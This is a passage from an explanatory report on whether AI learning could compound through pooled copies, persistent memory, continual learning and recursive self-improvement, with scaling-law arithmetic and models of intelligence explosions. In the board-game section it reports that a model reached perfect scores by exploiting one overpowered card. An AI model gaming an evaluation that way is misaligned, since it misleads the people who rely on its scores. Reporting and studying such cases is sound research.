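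The time between merges matters too. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured the effect using perplexity, or how unsure a model is about the next token (lower is better). With two copies, perplexity was 34.1 with constant synchronisation, 35.4 when the copies merged every 128 steps and 36.4 when they merged every 512. With four copies, merging every 128 steps gave 33.3, slightly better than constant synchronisation, so merging less often didn't always raise perplexity.

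These experiments are easier than pooling the experience of deployed copies. The copies in a DiLoCo run are trained on one objective and merge before they drift far apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the method tolerates copies trained on different kinds of data. But a copy that has spent a year on tax law and another that has spent a year on chip design may have diverged much more than copies that separated a few hundred steps ago.

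*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) describes distillation, which trains one model to reproduce the combined outputs of several. Because distillation doesn't average weights, it works even when the original models' weights are incompatible. But it requires another round of training, and the new model can learn only what the originals' outputs on the chosen examples reveal.

Pooling can be almost perfectly efficient when the tasks are separate. Researchers at the USC Viterbi School of Engineering had 102 agents learn a different task each and then share the results. This was 101.5 times as fast as having one agent learn all the tasks, even counting the time for communication and merging. No agent repeated another's work, which is the most favourable case for copying.

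### A thousand times the experience

Even if what a thousand copies learn could be merged perfectly, the model wouldn't become a thousand times better. In the re-estimated scaling law for language models, the part of the loss due to limited data is proportional to D^(−0.366), where D is the amount of training data. A thousand times the data divides this part by 1,000^0.366, or about 12.5.

For a model of Chinchilla's size, trained on as much text as Chinchilla, the data term is 0.075 and the model-size term is 0.082. Pooling the experience of 1,000 copies, each with that much data, lowers the data term to 0.006 and leaves the model-size term unchanged. The removable loss falls by 44%, from 0.157 to 0.088. To reduce it much further, the developer would have to train a larger model.

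Overlap between the copies' experiences reduces the gain. Suppose that a share s of each copy's experience is the same for every copy, the rest is unique, and nothing is learned from repeated data. A thousand copies then supply s + 1,000(1 − s) times as much distinct data as one copy.

| Share of experience in common | Distinct data, relative to one copy | Data term divided by | Removable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
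| 0% | 1,000 | 12.5 | 0.088 |
| 50% | 501 | 9.7 | 0.089 |
| 90% | 101 | 5.4 | 0.095 |
| 99% | 11 | 2.4 | 0.113 |

Moderate overlap between the copies' experiences reduces the gain only a little, because under the power law most of the extra data adds little anyway. Severe overlap reduces it more, and is plausible for a chatbot because millions of users ask similar questions and every copy tends to make the same mistakes. If all the available work contains only 50 times as much distinct experience as one copy encounters, the data term can't shrink by more than a factor of about 4.2, whether 1,000 copies do the work or a million. In that case, the model would learn more from new kinds of work than from additional copies.

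The exponent comes from predicting text, so these figures illustrate the size of the effect but don't forecast what deployed agents would learn. Agents might learn things in a factory or a laboratory that text doesn't contain. But learning from pooled experience would have to follow a very different law for a thousand copies to multiply ability by a thousand.

### Many attempts at one problem

Copies can also tackle the same problem independently. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

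1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts succeeds about 10% of the time, at least one of 100 succeeds 63% of the time, and at least one of 1,000 succeeds almost always. The chance that none succeeds falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

Averaged over many problems, the improvement is usually slower. Suppose a test has four equally large groups of problems, and a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt is 10% in the first group, 1% in the second, 0.1% in the third and 0.01% in the fourth. One attempt per problem solves 3% of the test, 10 attempts solve 19%, 100 solve 43%, 1,000 solve 68% and 10,000 solve 91%. Over most of this range, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 25 percentage points. The easy problems are soon solved, so more copies then help only with the harder ones.

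In practice, the chance of success varies widely between problems. In Cheng and colleagues' BoxNet experiment, the model that solved 3.8% of puzzles on the first attempt solved only 34% within 1,024 attempts. It would have solved practically all of them if every puzzle had a 3.8% chance of being solved on each attempt. GPT-5 always failed a third of METR's 90-minute to three-hour tasks, and more attempts would probably do little for those too.

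These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, but a user needs to know which attempt is correct. Suppose 1% of attempts are correct, and an automatic checker accepts every correct answer along with 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 correct answers and 99 wrong ones, so about half of the accepted answers are right. Running a million attempts doesn't improve that proportion. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers, about one accepted answer in eleven is right.

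Voting can replace a checker only when the correct answer is the most common one. If 30% of attempts give the right answer and 40% share the same mistake, adding more votes makes the mistake more likely to win.

Making many attempts is therefore most useful where checking is easy and reliable. Genewein and colleagues list several recent achievements in such areas, including faster matrix-multiplication algorithms in 2025 and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts generated in a single batch in 2026. Many of the manuscripts have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. They also mention systems that hold tournaments between hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. A tournament can pick a promising candidate, but someone still has to test whether the drug works.

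Finding a correct answer this way doesn't improve the model, so its next attempt has the same chance of success. The model learns from the attempts only if training uses them. In a common form of reinforcement learning, copies make a group of attempts at each problem, and a program scores them against one another. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a model trained this way with the help of more than 800 computers in separate locations. Its developers discarded groups in which every attempt scored the same, because such groups don't show what to change.

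A model therefore learns most from problems it sometimes solves. If it makes 16 attempts at a problem with a 50% chance of success on each, nearly every such group of attempts contains both successes and failures. With a 0.1% chance, only 1.6% of groups do. More copies can find rare successes on harder problems, but the number needed rises as the chance of success falls.

### When copies would make learning compound

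A fixed number of copies can make learning faster without making it exponential. Suppose 1,000 copies gather experience without overlap and merge it perfectly, and only the data term of the scaling law matters. In one day they learn as much as a single copy would in nearly three years. But halving the data term takes about 6.6 times as much total experience, so after day 1 the next three halvings come around days 7, 44 and 294. A single copy would take a thousand times as long to reach each of these points.

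If K is the amount of useful experience the copies have accumulated, n their number and a the rate at which each one adds to it, then

dK/dt = an.

With a and n fixed, K grows linearly. If the number of copies rises in proportion to what they have learned, so that n = cK, the equation becomes dK/dt = acK, which is exponential growth. The same happens if n stays fixed and the rate a rises in proportion to K, because better copies learn faster. If the link is weaker than proportional, growth is slower than exponential. For example, if K has to quadruple before the number of copies doubles, K grows only with the square of time.

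The copies might create such a link by earning money that buys more chips, discovering ways to run on less computation, or finding methods that extract more from the same experience. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms together cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a developer with a constant budget could run four times as many copies each year, and the data term in the idealised example would halve about every 16 months. If people produce those improvements, the inputs grow exponentially but learning does not compound. Learning compounds only to the extent that the copies' own discoveries or earnings increase their number or make each one learn faster.

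## Would persistent memory make learning compound?

Persistent memory could make each copy learn faster without increasing the number of copies. A system that kept what it learned could use old lessons to pick up new ones, much as someone who speaks Spanish finds Italian easier. Current AI systems have ways of keeping lessons, but in published tests most of the benefit comes from the first few lessons.

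### What a system keeps after training

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes a learner by its weights θ and its state s, which is everything it stores outside the weights. An update rule U uses new experience e to change one or both:

(θ_new, s_new) = U(θ, s, e).

Continual learning is learning that continues after deployment and changes what the system can do later. Most deployed models have fixed weights, so only s can change.

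The most immediate part of s is the context window, the text a model can process at one time, such as instructions, documents and the conversation so far. Kumari (2026) explains in *AI amnesia* that a model doesn't recall an earlier conversation by itself. The application has to supply the relevant text again. If the application saves nothing, everything in the context is lost when the session ends.

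An external store keeps information between sessions. The application saves notes or documents, searches them when a new request arrives, and copies the best matches into the context. Suppose an agent discovers on Monday that a company's database records some prices in cents. If it writes that down, Tuesday's session can use it. Anything it didn't write down is lost, including the failed attempts that led to the discovery. The model also doesn't necessarily use more notes as the store grows. A program that loads ten notes per request loads 1% of a store of 1,000 notes, but 0.01% of a store of 100,000.

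### When does stored knowledge compound?

As with copies, stored lessons accumulate linearly if the system adds the same number each day. They accumulate exponentially if each lesson speeds up later learning enough that the rate of learning rises in proportion to the number already stored, K (dK/dt = cK). The table compares two stores that start with 100 lessons and at first gain 10 per eight-hour day.

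| | Day 0 | Day 10 | Day 30 | Day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons, constant rate | 100 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| Lessons, compounding | 100 | 272 | 2,009 | 40,343 |
| Minutes per new lesson, constant rate | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Minutes per new lesson, compounding | 48 | 18 | 2.4 | 0.1 |

Learning therefore compounds only if lessons keep taking less time and effort to learn. Many can't, because they depend on running an experiment or waiting for a customer's reply.

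For learning to compound, stored knowledge has to speed up learning itself, not only reduce the work each task takes. An agent that knows how a database is organised can answer questions about it with fewer searches, but once it knows the whole layout, the number of searches stops falling. *Continual Learning Exam* similarly distinguishes accumulating knowledge about tasks from improving the process that acquires it, and reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for the latter.

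### How much memory does a context occupy?

The simplest form of persistent memory would be a context that never ends. This is expensive because, for every token in the context, a language model keeps two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it consults whenever it produces a new token. The memory they occupy is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens.

The 2 stands for keys and values, the heads are parallel parts of each layer, and the head size is how many numbers each head stores per token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model from 2025, has 94 layers, 4 key-value heads and a head size of 128. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes up

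2 × 94 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 192,512 bytes,

so a million tokens occupy about 193 gigabytes. That is more than two 80-gigabyte AI chips can hold, even before they load the model's weights. The text itself would take up about 4 megabytes. Other designs need less. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the keys and values to 576 numbers per layer, and with 61 layers it would need about 70 gigabytes for a million tokens.

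An operator can save only the text, but then the model has to process it again next time to rebuild the keys and values. An agent that adds 100,000 tokens a day and rereads everything each morning will have processed about 500 million tokens after 100 days to keep a store of 10 million. Compounding requires each day's learning to take less computation than the last, but here it takes more.

Weights store information much more compactly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on synthetic facts and estimated a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated about 3.6 bits by training models on random data, which they could only memorise. By these estimates, 235 billion parameters could hold 59 or 106 gigabytes. But Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact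 to reach 2 bits per parameter, and reached only about 1 bit with 100 exposures. A lesson learned on the job may occur only once, but a model can use it immediately from its context.

A memory store that grew exponentially would run out of space much sooner than one that grew linearly. Suppose an agent learns half a megabyte of new information a day and can use the entire 59 gigabytes to store it. At that constant rate, the space would take more than 300 years to fill. If the store instead started at half a megabyte and doubled every month, it would be full in 17 months.

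### Fine-tuning and catastrophic forgetting

The obvious way to put experience into the weights is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new examples. This can cause catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of earlier abilities that researchers observed in neural networks as early as 1989.

Forgetting happens because old and new skills share weights, and training on new examples takes no account of the old ones. Suppose a tiny network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has learned w₁ = w₂ = 1, so it correctly outputs 2 for the input (1, 1). It is then trained to output 3 for the input (1, 0). Since x₂ is zero, training changes only w₁, which rises to 3. The network now outputs 4 for the old input. It had enough capacity for both inputs, since the weights 3 and −1 would have been right for each, but training on the new example alone could not change w₂.

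Replay reduces forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on a series of tasks and measured how their scores on earlier tasks changed. In the hardest case, ordinary fine-tuning lowered those scores by 13.9 points on average. Replay that used the model's own outputs reduced the drop to 2.3 points with a replay budget of 1% and 0.65 points with 10%. At the 1% budget, the drop was 46% smaller than with ordinary replay.

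Training on a model's own outputs, known as on-policy training, also helps explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates supplied answers. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found this difference in two model families, on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. Reinforcement learning did at least as well on the new task. *RL's Razor* (2025) tested the explanation by comparing four training methods on science questions. Two were on-policy and two were not, and one of each pair also learned from wrong answers. Both on-policy methods reached the same score as the other two while changing the model's answer probabilities less. The size of that change on the new task predicted how much the model forgot.

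These methods help a model accumulate lessons, but do not reduce the training that later lessons need. Replay may even increase it. If the model has to replay 10% of the data from every earlier task, and all tasks are the same size, the 101st task takes 11 times as much training as the first. With 1%, it takes twice as much. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm he helped develop, but even a complete cure would not change how much training each new lesson needs.

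### Test-time updates and memory modules

Test-time training changes a model's weights while it is in use. The system builds a small training exercise from the problem, adjusts the model and then answers. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* describes an experiment from June 2025 in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had models write their own training notes and use them to update their weights. A model with a billion parameters went from solving none of the puzzles in a test set to solving over 70%. In a separate test, a larger model learned more from its own notes than from notes written by GPT-4.1.

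This is a large gain, but comparing performance before and after adaptation doesn't show whether a hundredth round of notes would help as much as the first. Test-time training leads to continual learning only if the system keeps the changes. If it restores the original weights after each puzzle, it starts the next one with no more knowledge than before.

Memory modules limit forgetting by giving new knowledge its own place in the network. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin et al., 2025) used a model with a large table of trainable memory slots, of which each token activates only a few. Training updated only the slots that the new facts activated unusually strongly compared with ordinary training text. After the model learned the new facts, its score on an older question-answering test fell by 11%, compared with 89% when full fine-tuning taught it the new facts equally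 well. The experiment measured how well the model kept old knowledge, so it gives no evidence that a fuller table speeds up learning.

Google researchers have proposed adding modules to a model during a period of "sleep". According to DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi*, the model collects new information in short-term memory while it is in use. During sleep, it stops taking input, transfers that information into small new modules, and then practises on data it has generated. Each module adds few parameters, but the number of modules grows with the amount learned. For a layer with a 4,096 × 4,096 table of weights, a typical small module might add 131,072 parameters, or 1/128 of the table, so 128 of these modules would be as large as the original table.

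### Agents that write notes and skills

Most recent experiments leave the weights alone and let agents keep notes or reusable procedures, often called skills. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, isolate the contribution of memory by running each system twice on the same sequence of problems, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start every time. Their normalised gain is

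(score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it gained 15 of the 60 points it was missing. The benchmark covers six kinds of work, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure labels. Halfway through, the tables change, so some of what the agent has learned is out of date.

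The best system kept the whole history in Claude Sonnet 4.6's context and had a gain of 25.4%. Having the same model keep its own notepad gave 18.2%. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems, but this depends on the model and the memory system. With GPT-5.4, a program called Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories automatically, did as well as plain context (20.2% against 20.1%). A more elaborate system called ACE had a gain of only 8.6% and was the most expensive. Agents often kept early false beliefs in memory after feedback had contradicted them.

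The best system's learning curves don't resemble compounding either. In sales forecasting, the benefit of memory appeared by the third problem and then held steady. In a radio-monitoring task, it grew steadily as the agent built a map of the channels in use, but there were only 13 channels to find. The system learned little in three of the other four tasks.

Other experiments vary the amount of experience directly. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) gave agents between zero and six basic tasks to learn from before testing them on harder ones. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) let three OpenAI models build up experience over up to 50 rounds on two sets of maths problems, AIME 25 and OmniMath. *Synergy* (2026) tested an agent with stored experience on software repairs from SWE-bench Verified.

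| Experiment | Early gain | Later gain |
|---|---|---|
| *EmbodiedCLBench* | Success rises from 8–10% to 28–40% after one practice task | No consistent gain from up to five more |
| *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, AIME 25 | 16.7% in the first 20 rounds | 2.2% in the next 30 |
| *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, OmniMath | 21.2% in the first 20 rounds | 3.5% in the next 30 |
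| *Synergy*, two models | Over 70% of the total gain of about 20 points by the fifth epoch | The rest, increasingly slowly |

On the maths problems, each later round added about a tenth as much as an earlier one. Part of this slowdown could reflect the ceiling on test scores. But the ceiling can't explain why the agents in *EmbodiedCLBench* stopped improving, because they were still failing most of the hard tasks.

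The content of the notes also matters. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested Mistral Large, with its weights frozen, on 97 tasks that required knowledge the model lacked. It succeeded on 6.4% of attempts without memory, 10.3% with a store of experience, 17.0% with a store of instruction and 28.9% with a store built by another model, Anthropic's Sonnet. A more capable model can therefore write more useful notes, but this advantage comes from the model and doesn't grow with the store. Reliability improved less. Mistral Large succeeded on all four attempts at only 3.1% of tasks, with or without its own notes, and at 9.3% with Sonnet's.

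### A board game and a scaling law

The best evidence on whether note-taking is getting better comes from Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that leading models showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs, although they could take notes throughout. Their scores stayed well below an experienced player's 20 out of 21 objectives. With an expert's strategy guide, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so they had trouble using good advice as well as producing it. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

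By October this had changed. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares runs of ten playthroughs with runs of two, scoring each run on the better of its last two playthroughs. Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the longer run in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. But extending runs to 18 playthroughs added so little that Epoch AI stopped doing so. An outside audit found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them, which may explain why more practice helped so little. Epoch AI accepts that a better set-up might reveal more learning.

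High scores weren't always evidence of broad learning. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI, which has since banned the card.

ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) provides the most detailed learning curves. Its agents worked for at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, including scientific problems, software and mathematical proofs, with regular feedback. Scores on a single task could plateau for a long time and then jump, but the best score reached by time t, averaged across tasks, closely followed a curve of the same shape as the one Khatri and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, with working time in place of compute. Runs of 28 and 72 hours on subsets of the tasks also followed it.

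The proposed explanation for this curve contains the very feedback that compounding needs. Each task consists of many units of score, and every unit the agent has already unlocked helps to unlock others. If all units help one another equally, and x is the share unlocked, the theory reduces to

dx/du = βx(1 − x), with u = log(t/t_mid).

This is the logistic equation again, with β as the steepness of the curve and t_mid as the time needed to reach half its ceiling. But the curve is a function of the logarithm of time, so in ordinary time x at first grows only as a power law, in proportion to t^β. If β is 1, an agent that doubles its score between hours one and two takes until hour four to double it again and until hour eight to double it a third time. In this theory, old knowledge helps an agent gain new knowledge, but growth is still slower than exponential.

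The same study found that learning speed roughly doubled every three months across successive leading models. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to exponential growth, though it covers less than a year. But the gains came from developers releasing better models, and stored experience from earlier runs played no part in them.

### Is missing continual learning a bottleneck?

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) called continual learning "a huge bottleneck" on progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Zvi Mowshowitz's reply, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, summarises Patel's argument that today's AI can't replace most white-collar workers without continual learning. Mowshowitz is less sceptical than Patel about the pace of progress.

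The alternative is to work around the problem by training skills into models in advance and giving them long contexts. In an essay copied in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel argued that the effort AI companies put into this training is evidence against AGI being near. He reasoned that if models will soon learn on the job, there is no point in teaching them to use each piece of software beforehand, and if they won't, AGI isn't imminent. He expected some progress on continual learning in 2026 but thought reaching human level might take another five to ten years, so he did not expect runaway gains for the first company to make headway.

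With this workaround, METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index kept rising in 2026 even though models didn't update their weights on the job. Memory within a task has also become very effective. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent in an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when the test removed its reasoning after every move and 99.9% when it could keep that reasoning. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the second set-up also condensed long conversations, so the difference isn't due to retained reasoning alone. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model needed fewer interactions than the human baseline, so it learned these environments quickly.

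However, longer contexts don't reliably help. On the board game, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when Epoch AI condensed its history at 250,000 tokens than when the history could fill about 90% of the full window. For Claude Fable 5, the shorter limit lowered the score by 11.9 points.

Patel's claim about long jobs has also held up. *Continual Learning Exam* gives agents 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on earlier work. Even with feedback and a second submission, the best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. Unlike the gain Asawa and colleagues measured, these scores reflect general skill as well as learning. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks and found that none met its standard for an employee, though poor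 memory may not be the reason.

By late 2026, the lack of continual learning had not stopped models from improving, but it probably limited how much of a long job they could take over. The board-game results fit Patel's expectation of gradual progress better than they fit a sudden breakthrough. Continual learning would make AI much more useful in jobs that depend on local knowledge. But for learning to compound, a system would also have to get better at learning as its memory grew, and in these experiments extra experience mostly brought smaller and smaller gains.

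## When would self-improvement sustain itself?

Copies and stored notes bring diminishing gains when the learner stays the same. Recursive self-improvement would change the learner too, because AI systems would do the research that produces their successors. Better AI does more research, but the easiest discoveries come first, so each further improvement takes more research than the last.

### Good's argument and its missing premise

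The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has four steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
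4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 is reasonable. If people managed to build the first ultraintelligent machine, that machine would be a better designer than they are and should be able to improve on their work. The second machine would be a better designer still, so one can repeat the argument and get an endless series of better machines.

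But improvements can continue forever without producing an explosion. If the first machine has an ability of 1 and its successors add a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, every machine is better than the last but none ever reaches 2. Or each machine may be twice as good as the last but take three times as long to design. To get to step 4, Good needs a further premise, that each gain in ability at least makes up for any added difficulty in finding the next improvement.

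In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to Good's conclusion on this ground and add that a bottleneck elsewhere in the loop could also prevent an explosion. Designing better AI takes experiments, which need chips and time as well as thought, and step 2 makes such bottlenecks easy to overlook.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the missing premise with an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Each later doubling in efficiency also doubles the number of researchers the chips can run. The time between doublings depends on how many papers each one takes.

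| Papers needed for successive doublings | Months each doubling takes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | Progress slows down |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | Growth is exponential |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | Progress speeds up, with every doubling finished within 8 months |

Research gets harder in all three rows. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

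### The standard model

Economists describe this contest with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general. Write A for software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given amount of compute yields, and R for research effort. The percentage growth rate of A is

(dA/dt)/A = c × A^(−β) × R^λ,

where c is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort yields half the growth rate once A has doubled. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make discoveries only 1.62 times as fast, because some of them pursue the same ideas.

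Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling A lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Substituting A for R, and adjusting c, gives

(dA/dt)/A = c × A^(λ−β).

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Growth therefore speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1. When research effort grows steadily, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. This makes it possible to estimate r while people still do the research.

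The arithmetic is simplest with β = 1:

- **r = 0.7.** Twice as many AI researchers make discoveries 1.62 times as fast, but ideas have become twice as hard to find. Each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last.
- **r = 1.** The two effects cancel, every doubling takes the same time, and growth is exactly exponential.
- **r = 1.3.** Each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the last. The series 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … has a finite sum, so in the model infinitely many doublings finish within about 5.3 times the length of the first.

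With β = 1, the last case needs λ = 1.3, meaning researchers help one another more than they duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1 and β varies, the three ratios become 1.35, 1 and 0.85. At r = 1.3, all the doublings together then take about 6.8 times as long as the first. So r determines whether growth speeds up, but not how quickly.

A loop with r below 1 can still bring rapid progress. Eth and Davidson set λ at 1 and assume that the first doubling takes a month. At r = 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times better in ten months. In this case, learning compounds in a weak sense, because each gain still speeds up later gains in absolute terms, but the percentage growth rate keeps falling and A grows as a power law in time.

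Exponential growth is therefore a boundary case, which the closed loop produces only if r is exactly 1. But if r were close to 1, growth would be hard to tell from an exponential. With β = 1 and r = 0.95, for example, doubling efficiency after a thousandfold gain would take only 1.4 times as long as it did at the start.

### Growth driven from outside

Exponential growth arises much more easily when people do the research and their effort grows by a constant percentage each year. Suppose efficiency is growing so fast that ideas get harder to find more quickly than effort expands. Growth then slows. If it is growing too slowly, the expanding effort more than makes up for the harder ideas, and growth picks up. It settles where the two balance:

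growth rate of A = r × growth rate of R.

If research effort triples every year, efficiency eventually grows 1.7-fold a year at r = 0.5, threefold at r = 1 and 4.2-fold at r = 1.3. All three are exponential. But if AI took over the research and the outside inputs stopped growing, the growth rate would fall in the first case, stay constant in the second and rise in the third.

The steady growth in algorithmic efficiency since 2012 therefore doesn't show that a closed loop would keep it going. Estimating r requires both that growth rate and the growth rate of research effort. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different threshold model. In that model, progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and a loop can become self-amplifying before anyone can see an acceleration.

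### Estimates of the returns to research

Eth and Davidson take most of their estimates of r from Epoch AI, which compared improvements in several kinds of software with the research that went into them.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a kind of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
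| Programs that test whether a set of logical conditions can all hold | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They give the most weight to image recognition. The compute needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field. The 90% range for r runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so even this estimate doesn't rule out a value below 1. Preliminary work by Epoch AI suggested that r is at least as high for language models.

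The figure for algorithms in general rests on much weaker evidence. It comes from dividing a median improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Most programmers and graduates don't design algorithms, so their number may be a poor guide to the effort behind the improvements.

Eth and Davidson then adjust r upwards. The gains from better training methods multiply with those from improvements made after training and from ways of running models faster, which might double r. New abilities that the efficiency figures miss might double it again. Their best guess is roughly 1 to 4, but both adjustments are judgements rather than measurements. The image-recognition data also cover the computation needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers that fit on a chip depends on how much computation each one needs to run.

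The most serious weakness is that compute was growing throughout the period. If more chips led to some of the discoveries, counting only researchers understates the effort and overstates r. For example, if efficiency tripled each year while the number of researchers doubled, r would be 1.6. But if researchers and their experimental compute together amounted to a fourfold increase in effort, r would be 0.8, which implies that the loop slows down instead of running away. Eth and Davidson accept the objection and lower their range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware. That range spans the threshold, so the loop could do either.

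### Can software replace experiments?

How far to lower r depends on how well additional thinking can substitute for additional experiments. Suppose research effort combines AI researchers, whose number is proportional to A, with a quantity of experiments E:

R = A^s × E^(1−s).

The exponent s is the share of research effort that comes from thinking. With E fixed, R grows only as A^s, so acceleration requires s × r > 1. This means r has to exceed 2 if s is one half, and 3 if s is one third. Cutting the range for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 has the same effect as setting s at one half. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. In their framework, an input's share of spending measures its contribution if companies spend efficiently. Setting s at one third would lower the 1–4 range to 0.3–1.3.

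Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If a method halves the compute needed to train a test model, the same chips can run twice as many tests. E then grows in proportion to A, and the condition returns to r > 1. Researchers can also test ideas on small models and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. A large supply of AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, debug them beforehand and stop them as soon as the result was clear.

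This reply is weaker if the important experiments have to be large, because small ones would then be less informative. If an idea has to be tested on a model that uses a tenth of the company's chips, the company can run at most ten such tests at once, and better software makes the model more capable without raising that limit.

Some historical evidence supports the pessimistic case. Cunningham and colleagues report a finding by Gundlach and others that pre-training efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales, but only 1.5-fold at small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability C equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A reaches T, better algorithms don't raise capability until the developer gets more chips.

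Cunningham and colleagues give another explanation for the same evidence. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so their researchers had good reason to look for methods that work well at large scale. If compute stopped growing, they might look for other methods and find them. Past data can't easily distinguish these explanations, because AI research has never expanded for long without compute growing too. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well researchers and experimental compute substitute for each other from changes in their relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues say the results were inconclusive.

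### Training time

Even with plenty of compute, a new model takes time to train. In the example with r = 1.3, if the first doubling takes a month, the eighteenth takes less than a day. A company whose training runs last several weeks couldn't keep to that schedule.

Eth and Davidson answer that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a developer can cut each run to a third of its length and use ten times as much effective compute. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools, need no new training run. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay a software explosion but not prevent it.

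Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026) that this delay can prevent capability from becoming infinite at a finite date. If the time for one trip round the loop, which he calls the generation time, can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, however large. Suppose every generation takes a year and squares the ability of the last, so that ability goes from 2 to 4, 16 and 256. This growth is faster than any exponential, but ability is still finite in every year.

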